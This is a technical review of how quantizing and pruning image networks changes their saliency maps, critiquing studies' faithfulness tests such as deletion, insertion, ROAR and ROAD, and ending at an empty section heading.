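Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2024), in *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception*, compared maps for 10,000 ImageNet photographs using Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. At 8 bits, the average correlation with the full-precision map was 0.89 for SqueezeNet, 0.88 for VGG16, 0.76 for MobileNetV2, 0.61 for ResNet50, 0.56 for DenseNet121 and 0.46 for EfficientNet-B0. As in the later study, VGG was stable and EfficientNet-B0 was the least stable, but DenseNet, the most stable design in that study, came second to last. Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 for applications where interpretability is critical, but this result suggests that its stability may not carry over to other tasks or other DenseNets.

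Rabbi and colleagues describe the earlier work by Kerkouri and colleagues as a study of quantization-aware training. Kerkouri's team used the quantization-aware module of PyTorch, a software library, because the library's other quantization tools block the gradients that Grad-CAM++ needs. But they note that they used it only for inference, to simulate the rounding. The networks may therefore never have been trained with rounding, so the results may not show how quantization-aware training affects maps.

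The study's 16-bit versions serve as an accidental control, because a 16-bit grid is about 257 times finer than an 8-bit one and rounding to it should hardly change a map. Yet the 16-bit correlations range from 0.75 for EfficientNet-B0 to 0.94 for ResNet50, and VGG16's correlation is 0.88 at both precisions. Something in the conversion other than rounding must cause part of the change in the maps, and for VGG16 it could cause all of it. The correlations for ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0 each fall by roughly another 0.3 between 16 and 8 bits, and that drop is easier to attribute to rounding.

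The maps moved, but not far off the objects. Kerkouri and colleagues used a separate network to outline the most prominent object in each photograph, then correlated the maps with those outlines. For DenseNet121, the correlation was 0.31 before quantization and 0.29 at 8 bits. EfficientNet-B0 had the largest fall, from 0.37 to 0.30, while MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet stayed at 0.40. A map can therefore differ greatly from the original and still locate the object almost as well, partly because the original matched the outline only loosely.

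The paper also compares maps by histogram intersection, which scales each map to sum to 1 and adds up the amount two maps share. At least one of the paper's figures on this measure for VGG16 must be wrong. The map's score against the object outline rises by 0.23, from 0.44 to 0.67, when the network is quantized to 16 bits. But the 16-bit and original maps share 0.93 of their total, so by the paper's definition their scores against any third map can differ by at most 0.07.

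### Accuracy before and after

Rabbi and colleagues' *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* gives no accuracy figures and mentions only "a marginal reduction". In the one photograph it shows in detail, EfficientNet-B0's confidence in its answer fell from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits. With two classes, the answer flips at 0.5, so the label stayed the same, but the network lost nearly all of its lead over the other class. If that is typical of EfficientNet-B0, its maps changed along with a large change in its output that accuracy doesn't measure.

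Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin (2023) report both accuracy and map differences in *Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment*. They compared full-precision and 8-bit versions of four networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The last column gives the root mean square difference between the maps, in grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

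| Network | Quantization | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Map difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | post-training | 69.76 | 69.49 | 29.2 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | post-training | 60.55 | 57.97 | 90.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | quantization-aware training | 71.88 | 71.66 | 79.5 |
| MobileNetV3 | quantization-aware training | 74.04 | 73.00 | 96.9 |

MobileNetV2 lost 0.2 points of accuracy while its maps changed by 80 grey levels on average. Even on the 2,500 photographs where its maps differed most, accuracy fell only from 69.21% to 68.93%. This looks like a clear case of maps changing with little loss of accuracy, although the extra training may have contributed to the change in both MobileNets' maps.

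Some of the largest differences Rogers and colleagues found may come from maps that flipped sign rather than moved. They used EigenCAM, which maps the strongest pattern (the first principal component) in the last layer's activations and uses neither gradients nor a class. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the same activations can give a map or its negative, and the paper describes no rule for choosing between them. The maps' localization scores changed by about a tenth of a percentage point or less.

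### Images that quantization caused to be misclassified

Rabbi and colleagues also examined images that the full-precision network classified correctly but the quantized one misclassified. On these images, the Grad-CAM correlations were negative on average. At 8 bits, the averages for individual architectures ranged from −0.626 to −0.051 on the food photographs and from −0.358 to −0.108 on the vehicles. Top-20% overlap was generally below 0.12, about the level expected by chance. The researchers conclude that when quantization changes a prediction, the network tends to rely on different regions of the image.

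Whether this follows depends on which class each map explains, which the paper doesn't specify. Grad-CAM shows the evidence for one chosen class, and software often defaults to the predicted class. With that default, if the quantized network mistook a pizza for steak, the full-precision map would show evidence for "pizza" and the quantized map evidence for "steak". Those maps would differ even if the network had not changed. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a single network's map for "cat" marks only the cat in a photograph of a cat and a dog, and its map for "dog" marks only the dog.

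With two classes, the maps can even be opposites. Standard training moves the two classes' output weights by equal and opposite amounts, so the two scores tend to mirror each other. If they mirror each other exactly, Grad-CAM's weighted sum for "steak" is the negative of its sum for "pizza":

$$L^{\text{pizza}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(S), \qquad L^{\text{steak}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-S)$$

Wherever one map is positive, the other is zero, so their correlation must be negative. If the values of $S$ follow a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation is about −0.47 even without quantization. The published averages fall on both sides of that value.

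The averages are also about as low at 8 bits as at 4 bits, where they range from −0.593 to −0.185 on the food photographs. If rounding error had displaced the evidence, the averages should have been lower at 4 bits, because the rounding step is 17 times larger than at 8 bits. A switch of class would have the same effect at both precisions.

The same problem may affect the overall averages. DenseNet161's Grad-CAM correlations at 8 bits have a mean of 0.977 and a standard deviation of 0.147, so they can't all be close to 1. If one image in a hundred had a correlation of about −0.4 and the rest about 0.99, the mean and standard deviation would be close to those reported. A few misclassified images could produce that pattern.

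The researchers would need to compute both maps for the same class to settle this. They may have done so, since their deletion and insertion tests always used the class predicted by the full-precision network. If they did, the negative correlations would be much stronger evidence that the networks' use of the image had changed.

### How rounding error reaches a map

Rounding replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

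$$\hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/\Delta)$$

If the weights run from −1 to 1, the rounding step is about 0.008 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits, and each weight changes by at most half a step. At 4 bits, 0.28 and 0.32 both become 0.27, while 0.35 becomes 0.40, so rounding can either close the gap between two weights or widen it.

The errors then pass into the activations. A neuron multiplies each incoming activation $a_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results. If rounding changes the weight by $e_i$, and earlier layers have already changed the activation by $d_i$, the neuron's sum changes by

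$$\sum_i e_i a_i + \sum_i w_i d_i + \sum_i e_i d_i.$$

The first term is the new error from rounding this layer's weights. The second is error from earlier layers, which this layer's weights can enlarge or cancel. The third is usually small. When only the weights are rounded, every $d_i$ is zero in the first layer because the pixels haven't changed. From the second layer onward, error from earlier layers combines with the new error.

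Gradients can change much more abruptly than activations. The gradient of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when it is negative. If rounding shifts that input from 0.01 to −0.01, the activation barely changes, but the gradient drops from 1 to 0, so no gradient passes back through the neuron.

The four map methods respond to these changes differently:

- Grad-CAM needs gradients only as far back as one late layer. In a network like ResNet, which averages its last activations and feeds them to a single linear layer, those gradients depend only on that layer's weights. Switched neurons further back affect the map only through the activations.
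- Integrated Gradients needs gradients all the way back to the pixels, so a switched neuron in any layer can affect it, but averaging along the path softens the jumps.
- In LRP, a neuron's share of the relevance shrinks gradually as its activation approaches zero, without a jump.
- LIME responds to rounding only if the outputs for its altered images change.

For Integrated Gradients, there is an exact link between the change in the output and the change in the map. *Fine-Grained Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision Language Models with Quantization-Aware Integrated Gradients* (2026) defines the quantization error as a function of its own, $G(x) = f(x, w) - f(x, w^q)$, where $w^q$ are the quantized weights. The paper applies Integrated Gradients to $G$ to find which parts of an input contribute most to the error. Differentiation and integration are both linear, so if both networks use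 the same baseline $x'$, the map of $G$ equals the full model's map minus the quantized model's. By completeness,

$$\sum_i \big(\mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{full}} - \mathrm{IG}_i^{\text{quantized}}\big) = G(x) - G(x').$$

When a map's values sum to the difference between the model's scores on the photograph and the baseline, and quantization leaves both scores unchanged, the changes across all pixels must cancel. The change at any one pixel can still be large. Suppose a full model computes $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and a compressed one computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$. When both inputs are 1, each model outputs 1, but with a baseline of zero their maps are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). This partly explains how maps can differ so much when accuracy hardly changes. Maps have even more room to change when only accuracy is preserved, because the score itself can change as long as the right class still scores highest.

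### Early layers matter most

Chung and colleagues quantized VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4 bits one layer at a time to find out where in the network the damage arises. They started at the input and kept each layer quantized as they moved to the next. At every stage they compared the Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LRP maps for 500 ImageNet photographs with the full-precision maps. They also measured the root mean square difference between the quantized and full-precision networks' activations at that layer.

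Errors from early layers did more harm to the maps, even though the activation error grew fastest in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and in the middle layers of VGG-16. The researchers had expected the maps to deteriorate most where the activation error grew most. They suggest storing early layers more precisely and compressing later ones more, but they didn't test such a network.

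The procedure may exaggerate the role of early layers because it always quantized them first, when the maps were still intact and had the most similarity to lose. The maps had already changed by the time later layers were quantized. Quantizing a single layer at a time, or starting from the output, would separate a layer's importance from its place in the order of quantization. Activation error is also hard to compare between layers because the measure accounts for the number of activations but not their typical size.

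LRP maps drifted least. Chung and colleagues don't explain why, but the gradual way LRP treats neurons near zero may be part of the reason. Low drift doesn't necessarily make a map better, since a map that barely depended on the weights would also drift little.

Their claim that quantized models focus more on irrelevant features is based on example images in which the 4-bit networks' maps no longer fit the object. The examples show that the map methods assign high scores to different places after quantization, but not that the network's answer depends more on those places, because the researchers never altered the background and measured the output. They also didn't score the maps against object outlines or report the accuracy of the 4-bit networks, so some of the poorly fitting maps may belong to images the networks could no longer classify.

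*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) tested ResNets at precisions from 32 bits down to 2 and found that sensitivity to both shape and texture declined as precision fell. This behavioural result suggests a general loss of sensitivity rather than a shift from one cue to the other. The test doesn't show whether the background gained influence, because shape and texture are not regions of the image.

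### Vision transformers

*SPA-Q* (2026) studies transformers that estimate depth from a single photograph. At 4 bits, rounding error accumulates from layer to layer and distorts the networks' attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on the others. These maps are part of the network's computation, so they don't explain an output the way Grad-CAM maps do. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) studies language models, which are also transformers, but it examines explanations written in words rather than maps.

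As in Chung and colleagues' experiment, the size of the internal error predicts the damage poorly. A transformer computes raw attention scores and converts them into shares that add up to 1. *SPA-Q* shows that reducing the average error in the raw scores doesn't consistently improve the shares, because the shares depend only on the differences between scores. If two patches have scores of 1 and 0, their shares are 73% and 27%. Adding 0.5 to both scores leaves the shares unchanged. Adding 0.5 to the first and subtracting 0.5 from the second produces the same squared error but changes the shares to 88% and 12%.

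*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports much smaller changes in a small vision transformer for medical images, trained with simulated 8-bit rounding from the start. The network scores each patch for each class and averages the scores to make its prediction, so its map shows the same scores that produce the prediction. Across 3,600 pairs of maps from before and after conversion to 8-bit integers, the mean cosine similarity was 0.99996, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.969. Only 240 of 964,920 predicted labels changed. Because the network already simulated the rounding before conversion, these results show that the conversion is accurate, not that a quantized network keeps the maps of a full-precision one.

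Angelakis also replaced all the trained weights with random ones, which should have produced maps unrelated to the originals. The top-10% overlap fell to 0.109, close to chance, but the cosine similarity was still 0.963. Unrelated maps can therefore have a cosine this high, which is a reason to be careful with the high cosines that Park and colleagues reported for pruned networks on ImageNet.

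## Does the moved map still describe the compressed model?

Tests of faithfulness alter the parts of the image that a map ranks highest and record how the network's output changes. Comparing a compressed network's map with the original network's map can't show whether the new map is faithful, because the comparison doesn't involve either network's output.

### Deletion and insertion

The usual test produces two curves for each image:

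1. Sort the pixels, or small blocks of pixels, from the highest score on the map to the lowest.
2. For deletion, remove the top block, for example by painting it black, and record the network's confidence in its original answer. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
3. For insertion, start from a blank or heavily blurred image, restore the blocks in the same order and record the confidence again.
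4. Calculate the area under each curve, with the share of the image changed running from 0 to 1.

If the map highlights the parts of the input the network depends on, the network's confidence drops early during deletion and recovers early during insertion. A good map therefore has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve. The insertion-minus-deletion gap is the difference between these areas.

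Suppose an image has four blocks, and the network's confidence in "cow" is the sum of what the visible blocks contribute: 0.6 from block A, 0.2 from block B, and nothing from C or D. A map that ranks them A, B, C, D gives these curves:

| Blocks changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence during deletion | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Confidence during insertion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

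The gap is 0.50. The reverse ranking would score −0.50, and random rankings would average zero, because both of their areas would average 0.40.

Suppose the compressed network draws 0.6 from C and 0.2 from D. A correct map of this network ranks C and D first and also has a gap of 0.50, even though the original map ranks those blocks last. Equal gaps therefore show that each map fits its own network, but not that the two networks use the same blocks. Swapping the maps would test whether they do. In this example, the original ranking has a gap of −0.30 on the compressed network.

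Real networks don't simply add up the contributions of separate blocks. They are also rarely trained on half-black photographs, so confidence may drop because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the evidence is gone.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to deal with this strangeness. Researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels (30%, say) with a uniform value, and train a new classifier on the damaged training images. They measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, then repeat the process with randomly chosen pixels. If removing the map's top-ranked pixels lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, the map marked information about the label that the remaining pixels couldn't replace.

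The new classifier is a different network from the one that produced the map, and it can learn to use whatever is left in the images. Suppose again that a compressed network recognizes cows by a wooden fence. A faithful map marks the fence, but once the fences are removed, the new classifier learns to recognize the cows themselves. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a poor score. An unfaithful map that marks the cow would probably score better, because the remaining grass and fences are weaker evidence. ROAR therefore tends to reward maps that mark the object, which makes it closer to a test of localization than it first appears. Removing the cow can also leave a gap with the cow's outline, which the new classifier can use to identify it.

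In their NeurIPS paper, Park and colleagues use a ROAR check to support their choice of Grad-CAM, which they say can detect the regions that reflect a model's decision process. They argue that any other method for finding the decisive regions is bound to mark similar ones. Results from their own uncompressed network give some reason to doubt this, because its Grad-CAM maps peaked inside the object in 80% of images and its LRP maps in only 65%. At least one of the two methods therefore often peaks somewhere other than the most decisive spot.

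A good ROAR result would suggest that Grad-CAM finds pixels that carry information about the label. It wouldn't answer Reviewer 1's objection, which was about whether a particular compressed network's maps show how that network decides. Answering that requires testing the network without retraining it.

### Quantized networks with new maps and similar scores

Rabbi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on their five quantized networks without retraining them. They altered the images in 16-by-16-pixel blocks over 50 steps, painting blocks black for deletion and uncovering them on a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They recorded confidence in the class that the full-precision network had predicted throughout the steps. The table shows the average gap for each network's own maps.

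| Network | Grad-CAM, full | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, full | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.293 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

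The contrast is clearest in EfficientNet-B0. Its 8-bit LIME maps overlapped with the originals little more than two random regions would, but the gap rose from 0.156 to 0.179. On these figures, the new maps describe the 8-bit network about as well as the old maps described the full-precision one.

A map can also stay similar to the original while becoming less faithful. VGG19's LIME maps still resembled the originals fairly closely at 4 bits, but their gap fell from 0.425 to 0.336, the largest loss in the table. DenseNet161's LIME maps hardly moved, but their gap was only about 0.1 at every precision, so a stable map can be a rather poor description of the network both before and after compression.

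Rabbi and colleagues infer from the stable gaps that quantization doesn't noticeably change the features responsible for the original predictions. But two networks can have the same gap while using entirely different blocks. The inference is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion that quantization can substantially alter how a model reaches its decisions. The missing experiment is to measure the gap on the 8-bit EfficientNet-B0 with both its own map and the full-precision map. If its own map has a much larger gap, the two networks depend on different parts of the image. If the maps do equally well, the difference between them is little evidence of what either network uses.

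The maps may well do equally well, because the photographs show a pizza, a steak, a bike or a bicycle, and a map can get a positive gap just by roughly locating the object. Suppose one LIME map marks the left half of a pizza and another marks the right half. Hiding either half removes a lot of pizza, so both maps would score reasonably well even if the network used the whole pizza. LIME's random sampling could produce two such maps from one unchanged network.

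The LIME gaps were also small to begin with. MobileNetV2's average at full precision was 0.056, with a standard deviation of 0.127 across images. If the values follow a bell curve, about a third of the images had a negative gap, meaning the ranking did worse than its reverse would be expected to do. Faithfulness this low has little room to fall, so the lack of a large drop is weak evidence that compression preserved it.

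Even a gap of 0.1 may be no better than a random ranking would produce. In the four-block example, a random ranking has an average gap of zero because deletion and insertion use the same filler. Rabbi and colleagues used black for deletion and blur for insertion. A blurred pizza keeps its colours and rough shape, so the insertion curve starts from a partly recognizable image, which could give any ranking a positive gap. They don't report the gap for a random ranking, which would show how large this effect is.

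Grad-CAM's gaps give firmer support. They range from 0.243 to 0.368 at full precision, and no network's gap fell by more than 0.02 after quantization. EfficientNet-B0's gap rose by a quarter at 8 bits, even though its maps had moved considerably. The photograph on which EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell to 0.539 was probably an unusual case. Insertion curves usually rise towards the network's confidence in the complete image, and the average area under them was 0.874 at 8 bits, so confidence on most complete images must have been far above 0.54.

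### Why confidence has to be separated from faithfulness

Deletion and insertion measure areas under confidence curves, so anything that changes a network's confidence also changes the scores. Suppose compression halves every contribution in the four-block example, leaving 0.3 from A and 0.1 from B. The map's ranking is still perfect, but the gap falls from 0.50 to 0.25. Dividing each gap by the network's confidence in the complete image, 0.8 before compression and 0.4 after, gives 0.625 both times.

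*Sparse but Not Simpler* pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with Wanda, a rule that removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and incoming activation. It then restored accuracy either by distillation from the original network or by fine-tuning on the correct labels. For 2,000 images, the study computed maps with a relevance-propagation method for transformers and compared each map with a random ranking of the same image's pixels. Both the deletion and insertion tests replaced removed pixels with zeros. Because the filler was the same, random rankings should give equal deletion and insertion areas, and for the original network both were 0.394.

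| Network | Confidence in complete image | Insertion area, map | Insertion area, random | Gain over random | Insertion area ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.394 | 0.205 | 0.770 |
| 70% pruned, distilled | 0.748 | 0.557 | 0.301 | 0.256 | 0.738 |
| 90% pruned, distilled | 0.524 | 0.321 | 0.082 | 0.239 | 0.599 |
| Not pruned, fine-tuned | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.384 | 0.324 | 0.790 |
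| 70% pruned, fine-tuned | 0.857 | 0.662 | 0.316 | 0.346 | 0.766 |

The maps appear to have improved in both distilled networks when measured by gain over random, but to have worsened when measured by insertion area divided by confidence, slightly at 70% pruning and considerably at 90%.

The gain rose only because insertion area fell more for random rankings than for the maps (by 0.312 versus 0.278 at 90% pruning). A heavily pruned network needs most of the image before it becomes confident, so a random selection of pixels raises its confidence very little, which lowers the baseline and makes the maps look better by comparison.

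Dividing by confidence corrects for the network's lower confidence but not for its fragility. If a network stays unsure until most of the image is visible, its insertion curve rises late even when the map ranks every pixel correctly, and the ratio falls. A fairer measure might be the map's gain over a random ranking, as a share of the gap between the random ranking's score and the network's confidence in the complete image. For the original network, that is 0.205 out of a possible 0.381, or 54%. The distilled networks reach 57% at 70% pruning and 54% at 90%. This rough calculation uses published averages and assumes that the network is never more confident in a partial image than in the complete one. Still, it suggests that the maps' faithfulness changed much less than either published measure implies.

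By the same calculation, the unpruned network reaches 64% after fine-tuning alone, and so does the network pruned to 70% and fine-tuned in the same way. Pruning seems to have added nothing here to the effect of fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuned control, a reader comparing the pruned network with the original would have attributed a ten-point improvement to pruning.

Much of the effect of fine-tuning was a general rise in confidence. In the study, dividing the fine-tuned control's raw class scores by 1.62 removed nearly three quarters of the difference between its predictions and the original network's. For example, if there are two classes and their scores differ by 1, the network is 73% confident in the higher one. Multiplying the scores by 1.62 raises that to 83% without changing which class scores higher or which pixels matter most, but it would change the areas under the deletion and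 insertion curves.

Rabbi and colleagues didn't adjust for confidence, so differences in confidence may explain some of the smaller changes in their table. At 8 bits, EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM maps had a larger insertion area and a smaller deletion area. Fragility alone would have lowered both areas. More extreme scores could have moved the areas in opposite directions, because with two classes such scores raise confidence when it is above a half and lower it when it is below.

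### Pruned convolutional networks

Three studies from 2025 measured faithfulness in pruned convolutional networks, with conflicting results. Two of them, by overlapping teams, used a test called ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD deletes the highest-ranked pixels first and fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the image look less strange than a black patch would. Researchers plot the network's accuracy as pixels disappear, without retraining it, and treat a steeper fall as a sign of a more faithful map.

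Suwal and colleagues applied ROAD to their ResNet-18, which was trained on ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) and kept its accuracy up to 70% pruning. They summarized each curve by the area above it. For plain gradient maps, this score peaked at 20% pruning and stayed above the unpruned network's at heavier levels. For Integrated Gradients, it hardly changed up to 20%, improved beyond 30% and was highest at 50–70%.

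The researchers saw background noise return to the maps at these same pruning levels, so the Integrated Gradients maps that looked worst were the most faithful by this test. If the test is right, the noise may accurately show that the network had started to respond to the background, which a cleaner map would have hidden. The steeper curves could also mean that heavily pruned networks are easier to disrupt, wherever the missing pixels are. Tracking accuracy at least avoids the confidence problem, because multiplying all the scores by a constant never changes which class comes first. But the paper's appendix describes the measurement as the probability of the correct class, which would bring the problem back.

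The traffic-sign study covered much lighter pruning. Suwal and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on two datasets, LISA, with 47 types of American sign, and GTSRB, with 43 German ones. They removed 19–20% of the weights by unstructured pruning or 10% by structured pruning, before or after training. They tested plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. On LISA, nearly all the pruned networks had steeper ROAD curves than the unpruned one, but on GTSRB the curves overlapped. Suwal and colleagues conclude that pruning consistently makes maps more faithful, which the GTSRB results don't support. Pruning also didn't make the maps measurably more concentrated. The Gini index mostly changed by 0.01 or less, and its largest change was a fall of 0.25.

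Loss of accuracy could explain the difference between the datasets. The pruned VGG networks lost 2 to 6 points on LISA, from 97.6%, while on GTSRB all but one lost less than 2.5 points and several lost none. A network that has already lost accuracy might fail sooner when pixels are removed. But a ResNet-18 on LISA counts against this explanation. After structured pruning and fine-tuning, its accuracy was 99.4%, compared with 98.3% for the unpruned version, yet its Integrated Gradients curve still fell the most sharply. That network had trained for another 50 passes through the data, and the study has no unpruned network with the same extra training, so the cause could be the extra training rather than the pruning.

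The unpruned ResNet-18's curve was almost flat, which the researchers take as evidence that its maps are unfaithful. It could equally mean that the network recognizes a sign from several redundant parts, such as its shape, colour and lettering. If any one of them is enough, removing the top-ranked part leaves accuracy unchanged even when the map is correct.

Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested networks that simultaneously label every pixel with an object class and estimate depth and the direction each surface faces. They pruned a DeepLab network by removing individual weights and two SegNet-based networks by removing whole channels or filters, at levels from 50% to about 94%. The images showed indoor rooms and city streets. Because Grad-CAM requires a class to explain, they divided depth into five ranges and surface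 directions into eight.

Their test removes patches of similar pixels in order of average Grad-CAM score, divides each output by the output for the intact image, and takes the area above the resulting curve. For object classes, this division corrects for an overall change in output size, much as dividing by confidence does. For depth and surface direction, they instead measured how far the output moved from its original value.

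Faithfulness stayed roughly constant up to 75% pruning for depth and up to about 90% for surface direction. For object classes, it declined only at around 90%, and only in networks that had lost whole channels or filters. Demetriou and colleagues consider the risk negligible because by the time faithfulness fell, the networks were too inaccurate to deploy. The lower scores in those networks may not be due to the maps. A badly damaged network might produce nearly the same depth estimate for any image, in which case no map could identify patches whose removal changes the estimate. Removing individual weights appeared to preserve faithfulness better, but this is also uncertain because that method was tested only on DeepLab and the others only on SegNet.

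The clearest conflict is at 50–70% pruning, where Integrated Gradients maps became more faithful on ImageNette while Grad-CAM maps in the multi-task networks stayed about the same. The different map methods may explain some of this, and so may fragility, meaning that a pruned model's output drops faster whichever inputs are deleted. In the fine-tuned transformers of *Sparse but Not Simpler*, the maps' advantage over random rankings in deletion area shrank from 0.175 without pruning to 0.009 at 90%. The maps' area fell from 0.210 without pruning to 0.180 at 70% and 0.084 at 90%, while the area for random rankings fell from 0.385 to 0.317 and then to 0.093. Neither the ImageNette nor the traffic-sign study reports a random ranking, so fragility could also explain their steeper curves.

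## Does a shifted map mean that the model relies on different parts of the input?

A shifted map alone does not show that a compressed model relies on different parts of the input. A model relies on a region if its output changes when the content of that region changes. Map methods compute related quantities, such as the slope of the output at one image. These quantities can change a lot without any change in reliance, and can stay the same when reliance changes.

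### A model with two inputs

Suppose a model takes only two numbers, $x_1$ for the object and $x_2$ for the background, and that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ in a photograph of a cow. The full model's logit for "cow", which is its raw score before conversion to a probability, is $2x_1$. After compression the logit is

$$2x_1 + 0.1\sin(10x_2).$$

A gradient map scores each input by the slope of the logit with respect to that input. The object's slope is 2 in both models. The background's slope is 0 in the full model and $\cos(10x_2)$ in the compressed one. At $x_2 = 0$ the compressed model's background slope is 1, so the background's share of the map rises from zero to one third. But the background adds only $0.1\sin(10x_2)$ to the logit, so changing it from $x_2 = 0$ can move the logit by at most 0.1, while removing the object lowers it by 2.

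The slope of a ripple is its height multiplied by its frequency, so a smaller ripple with a higher frequency can distort the map even more. With $0.01\sin(1000x_2)$, the background would receive five sixths of the map but could move the logit by only 0.01. Compression might add small irregularities, for instance when rounding switches ReLU neurons on or off, though they wouldn't form a sine wave.

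The opposite error is harder to notice. Suppose the compressed model's logit is instead

$$2x_1 - 3\min\big(1, \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2 - 5)\big).$$

The background term is zero until $x_2$ reaches 0.5, and from 0.6 up it subtracts 3 from the logit. At $x_2 = 0$ this term is flat, so the gradient map is identical to the full model's. Changing the background so that $x_2 = 1$ lowers the logit from 2 to −1, and the model no longer recognizes the cow. Testing accuracy wouldn't reveal this failure either if $x_2$ is below 0.5 in every test photograph.

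| Logit | Gradient map at the photograph (object, background) | Largest change in the logit from changing the background |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ (full model) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| with a ripple | (2, 1) | 0.1 |
| with a distant step | (2, 0) | 3 |

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can give the same label to every input and still have completely different gradients everywhere except close to the boundary between classes. To build the second classifier, they take any unrelated function with limited range and shift it up wherever the first classifier's label is positive and down wherever it is negative.

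For example, suppose the first model labels a photograph "cow" whenever $x_1$ is above 0.5. The second model's logit could be $\sin(10x_2) + 2$ in those photographs and $\sin(10x_2) - 2$ in all others. The first expression is always positive and the second always negative, so the labels still depend only on the object. Away from the boundary, however, the slope for the object is zero, so the gradient map highlights only the background. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, but the proof shows that matching labels do not limit how much gradient maps can differ.

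### Limits on Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients handles the ripple well. When the object and background contribute separate terms, the background's score is the change in its term between the baseline and the photograph, which for this ripple is at most 0.1. The distant step is harder to handle because the score depends on the baseline. The background scores 0 with a baseline of $x_2 = 0$ and 3 with a baseline of $x_2 = 1$. Both calculations are correct, and the scores differ because only the second baseline lies beyond the step.

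In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that when each feature contributes a separate term, its score depends only on that term. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

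The problem is that a feature's score depends on everything the model does between the baseline and the image, whereas a user usually wants to know what happens around the image itself. Suppose the photograph has $x_2 = 1$, the baseline has $x_2 = 0$, and the background term takes one of four forms:

| Background term from $x_2 = 0$ onwards | Background's score | Effect of a moderate increase in $x_2$ at the photograph |
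|---|---|---|
| rises steadily, from 0 to 1 at the photograph | 1 | logit rises |
| rises to 1 at $x_2 = 0.5$, then stays flat | 1 | none |
| rises to 2 at $x_2 = 0.5$, then falls steadily to 1 at the photograph | 1 | logit falls |
| stays at 1 throughout | 0 | none |

A score of 1 can occur whether the background helps, hurts or makes no difference. If compression changed the model from the second form to the fourth, the background would disappear from the map, but the model would respond to changes around the photograph exactly as before.

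The theorem imagines a user who sees only the map and must decide whether the model responds to a feature near the image. Sensitivity here has its statistical meaning, the chance of detecting a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't. Measured on the hardest models of each kind, every decision rule satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

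A coin toss achieves a total of 1, so the map is no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and that the class of models is rich enough to include bent lines like those in the table. ReLU networks easily meet the second condition. The theorem also extends to groups of features, such as all the background pixels.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce the hardest models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined averages over a family of models that includes $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at $x = 1$ the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. The published condition on the baseline seems too loose to guarantee this. With a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, the signs disagree about 31%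 of the time, but with a baseline fixed at 0.9, which the condition also allows, they disagree only about 1% of the time.

Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether the maps could predict the effect of changing a single feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. But the image experiments changed one pixel at a time, and a map that fails to rank single pixels might still separate an object from its background.

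Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. In the ripple example, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 0.01 moves the logit by almost exactly 0.01, as the slope predicts. For much larger changes, such as replacing a field with a beach, they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs and observing the output.

### Grad-CAM on a network that can't see part of the image

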